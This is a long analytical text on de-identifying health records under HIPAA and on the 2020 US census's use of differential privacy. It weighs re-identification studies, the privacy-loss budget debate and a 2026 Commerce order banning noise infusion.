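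The Safe Harbor version hides the widow's identity well, but it omits the month she fell, so the researchers can't use it. The cutoffs are also abrupt. If she were 89 and lived in an area of 20,001 people, the hospital could publish her exact age and the first three digits of her ZIP code.

The other route is Expert Determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge and experience must determine that there is a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could use the data, alone or with other reasonably available information, to identify a patient. The expert must also document the methods and results, but needs no particular degree or licence.

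HHS suggests checking whether each fact about the patient stays the same over time, whether outsiders can find it next to a name, and how much it sets the patient apart. The widow's birth date is risky on all three counts. Her blood sugar is much less risky because it varies and rarely appears in public records. *Assessing and Minimizing Re-identification Risk in Research Data* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2019) similarly starts with the facts that also appear in outside sources, then looks for combinations that only a few people share.

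The expert can then withhold a fact (suppression), give it in less detail (coarsening), or change it slightly at random. In the table, the expert has widened the widow's age group to keep the month and a rough location. The hospital could also have the researchers sign an agreement not to identify anyone.

Many experts use a standard called k-anonymity, which requires each record to match at least *k* people on the facts that an outsider could plausibly look up. HHS sets no value for *k* and no numerical limit on risk. Bradley Malin, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University who helped draft the HHS guidance, told a federal advisory committee that experts measure the risk in at least three ways (Malin, 2016, *Prepared Statement of Bradley Malin, Ph.D*).

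Suppose three patients in the file, and 900 residents of western New Hampshire, are women aged 85 or older. A neighbour who knows that the widow is in the file has a one in three chance of picking her record. A stranger who doesn't know which residents are in the file has to match the record against all 900, so the chance of being right is one in 900. The expert could also average the risk over every patient in the file, which would hide the widow's exposure if most patients were in larger groups. The words "very small" do not specify which of these measures to use.

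Expert Determination still limits the risk allowed. HHS advises experts to balance risk against usefulness when they choose how to alter the data, but "data utility does not determine" whether the result meets the standard. An expert therefore can't accept a larger risk because the research on falls is important. This is the previous section's mixed view, which allows balancing within a fixed limit. The main difference between the routes is that HHS set the limit once for everyone under Safe Harbor, while an expert sets it again for each release.

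### How many people the list leaves exposed

Benitez and Malin (2010), in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*, estimated the risk under Safe Harbor for every US state. They used the 2000 census, rather than an attack on real records, to calculate how many residents would be the only person in their state with their combination of birth year, sex and race. This would be the risk if an attacker already had a complete list of residents with those three facts.

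According to the paper's summary, the answer ranged from 0.01% to 0.25% of a state's population, or from one person in 10,000 to one in 400. The paper's detailed result for Ohio was lower, at 0.0003%. Hardly any state has only one white woman born in a given year, so the exposed people must come almost entirely from small racial groups. A low average risk can therefore hide a much higher risk for a minority, as with the town's Release B.

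Benitez and Malin also examined the "limited dataset", a less protected version that researchers can get by signing an agreement. It can include the patient's county and full birth date, and between 10% and 60% of a state's residents would be unique. The birth date makes much of the difference. If 200 men in a county share the same race and birth year, none is unique on those facts. With exact dates, a man is unique if none of the other 199 has his birthday, so the expected number of unique men is

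200 × (364/365)¹⁹⁹ ≈ 116.

The paper then considered a more realistic attacker, who had only the state's voter list. North Carolina gave its list away, and an attacker there could expect 1,431 correct matches to Safe Harbor records. New Hampshire's list cost more than $8,000, and an attacker could expect only one match, apparently by luck, because the list contained none of the three facts. The widow would have little to fear from this attack. In West Virginia, one expected match would cost $17,000. The same federal rule gives different protection in different states, partly because of decisions by election officials who may never have considered hospital records.

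Some of the assumptions behind these estimates raise them, and others lower them. Few attackers have a complete list of residents, so the first estimate is probably too high for most of them. But Benitez and Malin assumed that the records gave no location more specific than the state, though Safe Harbor often allows three ZIP digits. They also left out diagnoses, occupations and everything else in a medical record.

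Tests on real records are scarce. In one commissioned by HHS, a research team received 15,000 records of Hispanic patients, de-identified under Safe Harbor, bought commercial data about the public, and correctly identified two people, or 0.013%. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, published in 2011, covered 14 attacks, and the HHS test was the only one on health records that had been de-identified to the HIPAA standard. Malin cited this evidence when he testified that de-identification was generally working well.

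*Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, a 2017 study, gives a less reassuring result. It used records from research on pollution in people's homes, which included details of the housing. Even after grouping birth years into 10- or 20-year ranges, the researchers correctly named one of 32 participants in one California community and narrowed four of the 32 down to fewer than five names each. They had no success in two other communities. One person is too few to support a general rate of 3%, but the test shows that a file can comply with the list and still contain facts, such as the features of a house, that outsiders can look up.

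### Better policies than the legal one

Even if Safe Harbor's risk is acceptable, a different set of rules might give researchers better data at the same risk or less. Xia, Heatherly and colleagues (2015) searched for such rules in *R-U policy frontiers for health data de-identification*. Each set of rules, or "policy", specified in full how to coarsen patients' demographic details, for instance by merging certain ages. There were about 2⁷⁰⁰ possible policies, so they used an algorithm to search 20,000 of them, with demographic data from ten states.

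A record counted as riskier when it could belong to fewer patients. A policy counted as more useful when the distribution of the altered data stayed closer to the original. On average, the search produced a frontier of 5,000 policies, none of which could be improved on one measure without worsening the other. About 2% of these, or roughly 100, were both safer and more useful than Safe Harbor.

By these measures, Safe Harbor is like the town's Release C, which no weight could justify. This is plausible because a single national list can't fit every population. A state with thousands of residents in their early nineties might safely publish that age group, while merging some rarer combination of age and race that Safe Harbor leaves unchanged.

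However, a similar distribution is only a rough guide to usefulness. The researchers studying falls need the month of admission, so a file that gave only the year would not help them, even if it reproduced New Hampshire's age distribution perfectly. A demographic measure also does not detect a patient's unusual job or illness.

A hospital would also need an expert's approval to adopt one of the hundred better policies, since a policy that preserves more detail will usually keep something that Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove. But the finding doesn't count much against fixed rules, because HHS could run a similar search, choose a policy for each state and publish the results as new lists, which a clerk could follow as easily as the present one.

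### Medical notes and language models

All of these measurements concern tables, but doctors also write notes, in which the details that identify a patient can be spread over many ordinary sentences. One of Malin's examples was a patient "married to the deacon of the local church". That phrase contains no name, date or address, but only one church in the region had a deacon.

HHS applies the same list to notes, but identifiers are harder to find there. Most hospitals have too many notes for people to check by hand, and software makes mistakes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a trained model found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while tools that used dictionaries found 97%. The model had been trained on a different collection of notes, so a hospital should test such software on its own notes before relying on it.

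Even perfect software would leave a more basic problem. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that HHS designed Safe Harbor for tables and overlooked what a language model can infer from the rest of a note. According to Censinet, which sells risk-management services to hospitals, the study used 222,949 de-identified notes from 170,283 patients of New York University's health system. The models predicted six patient attributes, including sex, neighbourhood and type of insurance.

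Safe Harbor lets a hospital disclose a patient's sex, so predicting it defeats no protection. Predicting the neighbourhood matters more, because the list requires the hospital to remove it. An attacker who recovers the neighbourhood can search for the patient among a few thousand residents instead of a whole state. To name the patient, the attacker still needs an outside source that connects the facts to a name.

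Other studies examine that remaining step, mostly with other kinds of documents. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025), language models filled in the blanks in redacted text using related background documents. The best-matching document greatly improved the guesses, while a second added little, which suggests that the risk depends heavily on what else has been written about the patient. Direct identifiers such as names were usually harder to recover than locations, numbers or demographic details. *AgentDoxx* (2026), which studies AI agents that search the web for the people behind anonymised text, describes a growing number of studies in which language models have linked such records to real, named people.

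For patients with rare illnesses, the outside source may be a local newspaper. According to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date can together identify a child with cancer. Safe Harbor would cut the date to a year, but its list of identifiers doesn't specifically include the hospital or the diagnosis. The paper also cites a study in which researchers used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their Washington State discharge records, which contained no names or addresses.

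The paper argues that such combinations fall under Safe Harbor's catch-all for unique characteristics. If so, a hospital has to judge which combinations are unique, which removes much of the simplicity that made the list attractive. The paper proposes using a language model, with instructions specific to the hospital, to find details that standard software and human annotators both missed.

### Choosing between the list and the expert

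The list's main advantages are low cost and predictability. A small clinic can follow it without hiring anyone, and an auditor who finds a full ZIP code in a file knows the clinic has made a mistake. These advantages are greatest for tables with labelled columns, where it is clear what to delete.

The list can also be too strict. Krzyzanowski and Manson (2022) describe how uncertainty about Safe Harbor leads organisations to publish disease maps with very little local detail, or no maps at all. This harms people whose local health problems therefore go unseen.

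Safe Harbor also responds slowly to new attacks. HHS says that a hospital doesn't have actual knowledge of a danger merely because it knows of studies on re-identification. A hospital could therefore read Jiang and colleagues' paper and keep releasing notes under Safe Harbor, unless it concluded that particular patients were identifiable. HHS has a reason for this, since the rule would no longer be simple if clinics had to keep up with the research. But somebody else then has to update it. McGraw suggested that HHS review the list regularly, perhaps every two years, and prohibit its use in situations where it proved vulnerable.

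An expert can respond to a new attack as soon as it appears and can put an expiry date on an approval, but the quality of the judgement depends on the expert. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, from 2026, describes two groups' approaches. One group starts from attackers' motives and the damage they could do, while the other calculates the chance of re-identification from attackers' abilities and whether patients reveal that they are in a dataset. Both approaches are reasonable, and they could lead to different releases of the same file.

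Outsiders can seldom tell whether an expert chose well. HHS can demand the expert's analysis, but the hospital doesn't have to publish it, and McGraw found no independent system for checking such analyses. The hospital also selects the expert and may prefer one who approves more detailed data. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* is an exception, as it describes how a team assessed insurance claims for the Heritage Health Prize, a public prediction competition. The team kept the risk at or below the level under Safe Harbor, so the list served as a benchmark for the expert's judgement.

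The evidence supports using the list for simple tables and requiring an expert's judgement for doctors' notes and other detailed records. Malin suggested a similar division for genetic data. Experts should publish how they measured the risk, the limit they set for it and what they assumed about who will receive the data, so that other experts can challenge them.

A ban on unauthorised re-identification is another fixed rule that would help, whether records are de-identified by the list or by an expert. HIPAA does not forbid recipients to re-identify such records, although many hospitals forbid it by contract. McGraw discusses a legal ban, with possible exceptions for researchers who test how well the protection works. It would be hard to enforce against someone working in secret, but it would give the widow some protection and still let the researchers see the month in which she fell.

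## The 2020 US census: a numerical budget for privacy

Anyone may download the US Census Bureau's tables, so the Bureau can't make readers promise not to identify people, as a hospital can with researchers who use its patient records. For the 2020 census, the Bureau instead made random changes to almost all of its local population counts before publishing them. A committee of its executives controlled the size of the changes by setting a privacy-loss budget, a number that limits how much the published results can reveal about any one person.

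### Secrecy and local detail

Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the census, forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything in which the data from a particular person "can be identified". The rule makes no exception for useful tables. However, *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* explains that since Congress amended the law in 1975, the Bureau has routinely published counts for census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps. States use these counts to redraw electoral districts, and the figures on race help people check the districts for discrimination under the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The 6.2 million blocks with residents in 2010 had about 50 people on average, and some had only one.

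The law also doesn't specify whether "identify" covers only names and addresses or also characteristics such as age and race, according to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an expert panel's review. On the narrow reading, a table without names could hardly break the law. The Bureau prefers the broad reading. On that reading, almost any local table might break the law, because every statistic calculated from people's answers reveals at least a little about them. The Bureau therefore has to decide how much a table can reveal before it reveals too much, and the law provides no scale for measuring this.

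From 1990 to 2010 the Census Bureau protected its tables mainly by swapping. In 2000 and 2010 it looked especially for households that stood out from their neighbours, and exchanged their records with those of nearby households that had the same number of people and adults. Every block kept its true population, but some of the people in its tables lived elsewhere. The Bureau kept the swapping rate secret.

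### Rebuilding the 2010 records

Bureau researchers later tested whether an outsider could reconstruct individual records from the 2010 tables. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) starts with a block in Yankton, South Dakota, that had one resident. One table gave the resident's race as white. Another showed that the block's white resident was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he wasn't Hispanic. Combining the tables produces a record of his race, sex, age range and ethnicity that no single table contains.

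Solving larger blocks takes a computer. The researchers treated each published count as an equation, for example that exactly two of a block's records must belong to Black women aged 55 to 59. Software then searched for a set of whole records that satisfied all the equations. Using only 34 of the 180 sets of tables and putting ages into 38 groups, they found just one possible solution for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An outsider could do the same calculation and would know that the solution was unique.

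These solutions reproduced the swapped file, but swapping had changed little. Nationally, 92% of the reconstructed records matched people's original answers on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. When the researchers required the exact year of age, 47% matched. *Equitable differential privacy* mistakenly describes an earlier version of the 47% figure as the share of people the Bureau could "exactly re-identify", but the reconstructed records contain no names.

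To attach names, the researchers used commercial databases from around 2010, which gave people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. They matched 166 million entries to reconstructed records by block, sex and age, then copied the race and ethnicity from each record to the matching entry. The result was right for 68 million people, or 41% of the matches. With a perfect list, made from the census's own files, the result was right 78% of the time.

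Earlier versions of the experiment had produced lower totals, 17% of the population with commercial data and 58% with the census's own data. *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) reports that John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called those results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming" in court papers.

### What the match rates prove

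Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, thinks the results of the Census Bureau's re-identification attack prove very little. He and a colleague filled imaginary blocks with people whose ages and sexes followed the national pattern, then guessed the residents' ages and sexes at random. They assumed that a guess about race and ethnicity would be right 78% of the time, since 78% of people belong to the largest group in their block. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) reports that 41% of the random records matched on every characteristic, compared with 45% in the Bureau's attack.

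Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues gave the Bureau's reply in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023). They point out that the simulation counted a guess as correct if it matched anyone in the block, even someone an earlier guess had already matched. An attacker who guessed "woman aged 50" every time would score 57% by this method, although such women were less than 1% of the population.

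This is a serious flaw in the simulation, but the Bureau's comparison supports part of Ruggles's conclusion. Abowd and colleagues also tried assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block. With the commercial lists, this guess was right for 46% of the matches, compared with 41% for the reconstruction. The 68 million correct matches are therefore weak evidence of how much the tables exposed.

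The Bureau's better argument is that the tables harm a person's privacy only if they reveal something an attacker could not have worked out without that person's answers. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents are white, so anyone who guesses that a woman there is white will nearly always be right, even if she never filled in a census form. A test of whether the tables harm privacy should therefore look at people who differ from their neighbours.

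The researchers selected people whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one in their block, who were the only person there of their sex and age group, and whose block had a unique solution. For these people, the reconstruction was right in about 95% of matches, more than chance can explain. Guessing the block's most common group was right 3% of the time, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's population was right 21% of the time.

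However, the number of people involved is much smaller than the headline figures. The attack was right about 560,000 people, less than 0.2% of the population, when it used commercial data, and about 2.3 million people when it used a perfect list. The 95% rate with commercial data also covers only people whom the lists placed in the correct block. Only 37% of the commercial entries agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age group, and an attacker would not have known which ones. Ruggles expects that a private investigator who discovered how many reconstructed records were wrong would give up.

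Another critic, Muralidhar (2022), argues in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that the Bureau examined only one. This is a good objection to claims about people's exact ages, but it fails for the 97 million people in blocks where only one reconstruction fits when ages are grouped. Abowd and colleagues calculate that any two national reconstructions could differ on at most about 20% of records.

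Critics such as Ruggles and Magnuson also say, in *It's None of Their Damn Business* (2023), that there is no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Jarmin and colleagues answer that an attacker has no reason to announce a success, and that the Bureau generally doesn't confirm suspected breaches. Their reply weakens the lack of known cases as evidence of safety, but doesn't show that anyone has been harmed.

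The experiment shows that the 2010 tables exposed some people, most of them local minorities. It doesn't show how likely anyone was to exploit this or how much damage they could do. Many people don't regard their race as a secret, although Abowd and colleagues warn that similar methods could reveal an adopted child, a same-sex marriage or more tenants than a lease allows. Someone who treats the promise of confidentiality as a side constraint may think 560,000 exposed people are reason enough to change the method, but someone weighing privacy against accuracy also needs an estimate of the harm, and nobody has produced a convincing one.

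### Differential privacy, with one count

The Bureau chose differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's answers can change the probability of any published result. Let *D* be the full set of census answers and *D*′ the same set with one person's answers changed. A publishing method *M*, which includes some randomness, is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible publications,

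Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*].

The privacy-loss budget is called ε (epsilon). When ε is 0, changing one person's answers can't change the probability of any published result, so the publication can't depend on anyone's answers and is useless. When ε is 0.1, changing one person's answers can multiply a probability by at most about 1.1, and when ε is 1, by at most about 2.7.

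Suppose that six women on the widow's block, including her, live alone. A statistical office could add to this count a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The relative chance of publishing a number *x* is then e^(−ε|*x* − 6|). If she had answered that she lived with her sister, the true count would be five and the relative chance e^(−ε|*x* − 5|). The distances from *x* to 6 and from *x* to 5 differ by at most one, so neither chance can be more than e^ε times the other, as the definition requires.

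The standard deviation of this noise, a measure of its typical size, is √2/ε. At ε = 1 it is about 1.4 people, so the office might well publish 5 or 7 instead of 6. At ε = 0.1 it is about 14 people, and the office could easily publish 20, or even −8.

People call ε a budget because its values add up across releases. If the office publishes one table at ε = 0.4 and another at ε = 0.6, the two together satisfy the definition at ε = 1. Swapping has no comparable way to total the privacy loss. The guarantee also holds whatever the attacker already knows, even if the method is public.

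### How the budget rose

Engineers on the Bureau's disclosure avoidance team built the TopDown Algorithm, which adds noise to counts for the nation, the states, the counties and so on down to the blocks. It then adjusts the noisy counts so that they are non-negative whole numbers and the smaller areas add up to the larger ones. Early versions used Laplace noise, but the final version used noise from a bell-shaped distribution, which produces fewer very large errors. The final version's privacy guarantee also adds a tiny allowance, called delta, to the right-hand side of the inequality.

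The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee (DSEP), not the engineers, chose ε, and it reviewed charts of the accuracy available at different settings. In November 2018 it chose 0.25 for a trial census in Providence, Rhode Island, whose results did not need to be accurate. The Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.13* (2019) records the committee's assumption that the Bureau would trade privacy for accuracy only where there was a legal mandate or a "clear public benefit". In September 2019, DSEP approved a total ε of 6 for a demonstration that ran the new system on the 2010 answers, so that users could compare the results with the tables they already had. The Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) gives the split as 4 for people and 2 for housing, and states the goal of using the lowest ε that would meet users' legitimate needs.

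DSEP also decided which counts to leave exact. It kept state populations exact because they determine seats in the House of Representatives. It did the same for the number of housing units in each block, and for the number and type of group quarters, so that a prison could not appear in a block without one. In 2017 the Bureau planned to keep each block's population exact too, as in 2010, but it dropped this plan because so many exact counts would have weakened the protection. Jarmin and colleagues argue that even with exact state totals, the guarantee still covers everything in a person's answers except which state the person lives in.

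Users reported many problems with the demonstrations, including large errors in towns and American Indian reservations whose borders cut across the Bureau's hierarchy of counties and tracts. Some blocks had residents but no occupied homes, because the system added noise to people and housing separately. Users also found signs of bias. If noise changes an empty block's count to −3, the system raises it to zero, but a count of +3 can stay, so empty places gain people on average. Because the state total is exact, other places must lose people.

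The engineers redesigned the hierarchy and changed the adjustments, and DSEP raised the budget. By April 2021 the total for the redistricting tables was 12.2. In June, the Census Bureau (2021) announced the final setting of 19.61, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing. The last increase alone loosened the mathematical limit by a factor of about 1,650. The Bureau still refused some requests, including one for nearly perfect block counts, which it said would make a working protection system impossible.

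### What a budget of 17.14 guarantees

At ε = 17.14, the factor in the inequality is e^17.14, or about 28 million. Suppose a landlord puts the odds that the widow has an undeclared lodger at one to a million. The guarantee would allow the published tables to raise those odds to 28 to one. On this basis, critics say the Bureau damaged its statistics for a guarantee that means almost nothing. The National Academies' panel doubted that such high budgets "provide much actual protection". The budget for the redistricting tables and the more detailed tables that followed eventually reached 53.

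Defenders can answer that the 28 million is a worst-case limit, not a forecast. The budget covers every table about people in the redistricting data, and each count uses only part of that budget. If 100 counts involving the widow split the total ε of 17.14 equally, each would have an ε of about 0.17 and, with Laplace noise, a typical error of about eight people. An attacker would have to combine all 100 counts perfectly to learn as much as the limit allows.

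In a Bureau test, Abowd and colleagues applied the final settings for the more detailed tables to the 2010 answers and repeated their attack. The table shows the results when the attack used commercial lists, for the most exposed group, people who differed from most of their block and were the only ones in it of their sex and age group.

| Method | People matched | Race and ethnicity correct | Share correct |
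|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 tables as published | 587,000 | 560,000 | 95% |
| Swapping 5% of households | 723,000 | 710,000 | 98% |
| Swapping 50% of households | 485,000 | 371,000 | 76% |
| 2020 system | 193,000 | 42,000 | 22% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block | 649,000 | 136,000 | 21% |

Under the 2020 system, the attack was hardly more accurate than a random guess. Swapping half the country's households was much less effective and would have badly damaged the data. The 5% test did worse than the 2010 method partly because it didn't concentrate on the smallest blocks.

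These results are good evidence that the new system stops this attack. But the main attraction of differential privacy was a guarantee against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. At a budget of 17.14, the guarantee is too loose to provide much reassurance by itself, so the Bureau has to rely on experiments, as it did with swapping. Outsiders can still use the accounting to see how much of the budget each set of tables used, but not to establish that the total was safe.

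### Errors in small places and small groups

Ruggles (2024), in *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong*, objects that the Bureau deliberately added error to every population statistic for every area smaller than a state. The error is usually trivial for a large city, but the United States has thousands of towns, villages and reservations with only a few hundred residents. The census is the only reliable source of data for many of them. Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house* describes a home with 14 residents in the published data but five or fewer in reality.

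Block errors matter less for redistricting, because a district contains many blocks and their errors partly cancel. If 100 blocks of 50 people each had independent errors with a standard deviation of 14 people, a single block would typically be wrong by 28%, while the total for all 100 would typically be wrong by 140 people, or 2.8% of 5,000. The TopDown Algorithm does better because it also measures the larger areas directly. The Bureau also set a target for the Voting Rights Act. In places of more than 500 people, the largest ethnic or racial group's share of the population should be within five percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time.

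Researchers disagree about whether this was enough. Christopher Kenny and colleagues reported in 2021 that the noise could affect redistricting, and Jarmin and colleagues replied that the Kenny group's statistics overstated the error. A later analysis by Kenny's group, which the National Academies' panel cites, found that the adjusted data were about as accurate as swapped data. The errors were generally no larger than other census errors, such as missed households, but they could be substantial in places with few people. Such comparisons are difficult because the published 2010 figures on race also contain secret errors from swapping.

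The new method has a benefit and a drawback for racial minorities. Swapping had altered the records of households that stood out, but still left many of those people exposed. Differential privacy gives everyone the same formal limit on privacy loss, but, as Datta and colleagues warned, its errors are most serious for small minorities. Kenny's group found that the raw noisy counts were especially inaccurate for Hispanic and multiracial people, though later adjustments removed much of the error.

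Making counts equally accurate in percentage terms would give smaller groups less privacy. Suppose an agency wants a typical error of 5% for two ethnic groups, one with 6,000 members and the other with 60. That is an error of 300 people for the larger group and three for the smaller. With Laplace noise, the larger group's count requires a privacy loss, ε, of about 0.005, while the smaller group's requires about 0.47, roughly 100 times as much. The agency should ask the smaller group's members before accepting that loss.

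The Bureau also withheld a lot of detail. For 2010 it had published 61 tables about detailed racial and ethnic groups for areas as small as a census tract, which typically has a few thousand residents. For 2020 it planned four, spread over two files. It also cut the number of block-level tables in its main demographic file from 73 to 36, and released that file in May 2023, almost two years later in the cycle than its predecessor. Even accurate figures came too late for a planner who needed the ages of a town's residents in 2022. The pandemic caused some of the delay, but the panel mainly blamed the late change of method.

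### The budget as a social choice

John Abowd and the economist Ian Schmutte argue that mathematics can show which combinations of accuracy and privacy are possible, but that choosing among them is a decision for society. Jarmin and colleagues, who include both men, summarise the argument as follows:

1. More accurate statistics benefit the public, and more disclosure risk harms the people in the data.
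2. Given a method of protection, an agency can improve one of these only by worsening the other.
3. People value accuracy and privacy differently, so no setting is best for everyone.
4. The agency should therefore combine people's interests into one measure of social welfare, and raise ε until the benefit of a little more accuracy no longer exceeds the harm of a little more risk.

A simplified case shows how much the best ε depends on how society weighs privacy against accuracy. Let the total harm from a setting be the typical error in one count, √2/ε, plus *w* times ε, where *w* is the added error, in people, that society would accept to lower ε by one. The total is lowest when ε = √(√2/*w*), so the best ε is about 1 if *w* is 1.4 and about 10 if *w* is a hundredth of that.

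The first three steps are convincing. The fourth is open to Waldron and Nozick's objection to adding up different people's gains and losses. Nobody knows how to measure social welfare here either, and Jarmin and colleagues don't claim that an agency could do the full calculation.

According to Jarmin and colleagues, DSEP set accuracy targets for the most important uses and then chose the smallest budget that met them. This resembles a priority ordering with accuracy first. Once the Bureau had fixed the targets for redistricting, ε had to be large enough to meet them, which limited how much privacy protection was possible. This is surprising for an agency that started from a legal ban on disclosure.

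The consultation may have contributed to it. The Bureau met civil rights groups and privacy advocates, but the people who studied the demonstrations were mostly data users, who could see what the noise had done to their town's figures. All the complaints the Bureau listed in June 2021 were about accuracy. If the extra budget made a resident easier to identify, that resident had no way of noticing. Even among data users, many small organisations lacked the staff to comment before the deadlines. An independent representative for the people in the data, with access to the attack results for each proposed setting, would have made the process fairer.

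### Whether openness built trust

The Bureau published the system's code, its settings and eventually the noisy counts from before the adjustments. Having a defined measure of confidentiality often unsettled data users, though Data & Society (2019), a research institute, had thought it should be reassuring. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Democracy's Data Infrastructure* concludes that transparency "did not always strengthen trust".

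Part of the explanation is that users couldn't see the errors swapping had introduced. Jarmin and colleagues note that many didn't realise the Bureau had altered the 2010 data. When the Bureau openly described the new noise and published figures showing blocks with people but no occupied homes, the census seemed to have become less reliable, whether or not the total error had grown. Some of the earlier trust had depended on users not knowing that the data had been altered, and an honest agency should be willing to lose that trust.

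The Bureau could have avoided other losses. It adopted the method late in its planning, without having tested it in a census and without a backup. *Escalation of Commitment* (Muralidhar and Ruggles, 2024) treats the Bureau's persistence as a case study in that failing. In 2018 the Bureau asked users which tables they needed without explaining that the answers might determine where the noise went. It published the code years before the full account of the reconstruction experiment, which was its main reason for the change. The National Academies' panel also found that users still lacked an understandable measure of how much a higher ε increased the risk, and margins of error for the published counts. A town clerk who wants to know whether a population of 412 might really be 390 needs a margin of error, and the source code is little help.

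The Bureau had hoped to keep the trust of the people who fill in the forms. Ruggles and Magnuson doubt that stronger protection affects them much. They found that only five of 230 newspaper articles about census privacy mentioned disclosure to someone outside the government. People worried far more about the government itself, and noise in published tables does not stop officials from misusing the original answers. A Bureau study in the 1990s also found that promises of confidentiality had no significant effect on response rates. The evidence suggests that openness reduced data users' trust in the Bureau somewhat, while any gain in trust among respondents remains unproven. The dispute continued in a Florida lawsuit, and in 2026 an order banned noise from US statistics.

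## The 2026 order that banned noise from US statistics

The US Department of Commerce issued the order, DAO 216-26, which took effect on 4 June 2026. The department oversees the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates gross domestic product. The order bans both agencies from using noise infusion in the statistics they publish. Noise infusion means randomly changing data or statistics to protect the people in them. The agencies may still publish less detail or leave figures out.

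### From a balance to a ban

The policy section of the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) states that its "primary objective" is accurate and objective information, and commits the Department to "striking a balance of accuracy, confidentiality, objectivity, and relevance" for each product. But the next clause rules out balancing where noise infusion is concerned, because it makes any use of it inconsistent with the Department's policies, regardless of the product or the alternatives.

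The order then ranks the methods, leaving out noise infusion. Coarsening, which includes rounding, grouping and ranges, comes first. Suppression is a last resort, for when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.

The order ranks tools, whereas most priority rankings in data ethics rank values. It dictates which methods statisticians use but gives no figure for how accurate a table must be or how much risk of re-identification is too much. A cap on that risk would set the required result and let statisticians look for the best way to reach it.

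The order doesn't remove the duty of confidentiality, because a department can't repeal a statute and a clause in the order says it must not be read to conflict with any law. In August 2026 the Bureau's leaders answered questions at the Joint Statistical Meetings, a large annual conference. According to Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, the acting director, George Cook, said that the Bureau still reads Title 13 as forbidding tables from which outsiders could reconstruct people's records. The officials described a three-way trade-off among accuracy, confidentiality and detail. If the law protects confidentiality and the order puts accuracy first, the Bureau can only give up detail.

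A school district in a county of 3,000 people might want to know how many children will start school next year. With noise, the Bureau could publish a slightly wrong count of four-year-olds. Under the order, it might instead publish an exact count of children under five, and the district would have to guess how many are four.

### Rounding compared with noise

Rounding looks like a mild and honest alternative to noise, and for a single count it costs exactly as much accuracy as one common setting. Suppose an office rounds every count to the nearest 5. The published figure is then off by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. If these are equally likely, the typical error (the standard deviation) is

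√((4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5) = √2 ≈ 1.4 people.

That matches the Laplace noise at ε = 1 in the earlier count of women on the widow's block.

Rounding protects the widow much less than noise does. Suppose her nephew knows of 12 other women in the area who live alone, and wants to know whether she told the census that she lives alone too. Twelve rounds to 10 and 13 rounds to 15, so he can work out the answer with certainty from the published figure. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, no published figure could shift his odds by more than a factor of 2.7. If he started at even odds, he could be at most 73% sure.

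This happens only when a single answer changes the rounded figure. If he had known of 10, 11, 13 or 14 other women, the widow's answer would not have changed it, and he would have learned nothing. Rounding therefore protects her completely in four cases out of five and not at all in the fifth, while noise gives her the same partial protection in every case. Someone who cares about the average risk might reasonably prefer rounding, but anyone who thinks the office made a separate promise to each respondent will find the fifth case hard to excuse.

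Related figures make the problem worse. Suppose a table shows 10 people in each of four ethnic groups and a total of 50. A group that rounds to 10 has at most 12 members, so the true total is at most 48. But a total must be at least 48 to round to 50, so every group has exactly 12 members and the rounding hides nothing. The office could avoid this by adding up the rounded figures and publishing a total of 40, which would be wrong by eight.

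The Bureau's leaders said that they may still use a better version, probabilistic rounding, in which 12 becomes 10 three times out of five and 15 the other two times. This makes 12 and 13 much harder to tell apart, because a published 15 is then only one and a half times as likely if the widow lives alone. However, the typical error rises to 2 people, more than with the Laplace noise, and the published count can still reveal her status in some cases. A true 10 always stays at 10, so a nephew who knows of 10 others and sees a 15 can be certain that she lives alone.

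It is hard to see why this method is acceptable and noise is not. According to Jarosz and colleagues, the officials distinguish methods that leave the underlying records intact from methods that don't. Swapping alters records, but adding Laplace noise to a finished count leaves every record unchanged.

### The reasons for the order

The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* cites concerns that noise had made statistics "less accurate and less trustworthy". At the August meeting, officials added that noise is hard to explain to people who use the data, and that the White House budget office had repeatedly raised the matter. They offered anecdotes but no research. A Commerce Department spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, blamed "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" for undermining confidence. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less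 data* reports that she did not respond when NPR asked for examples.

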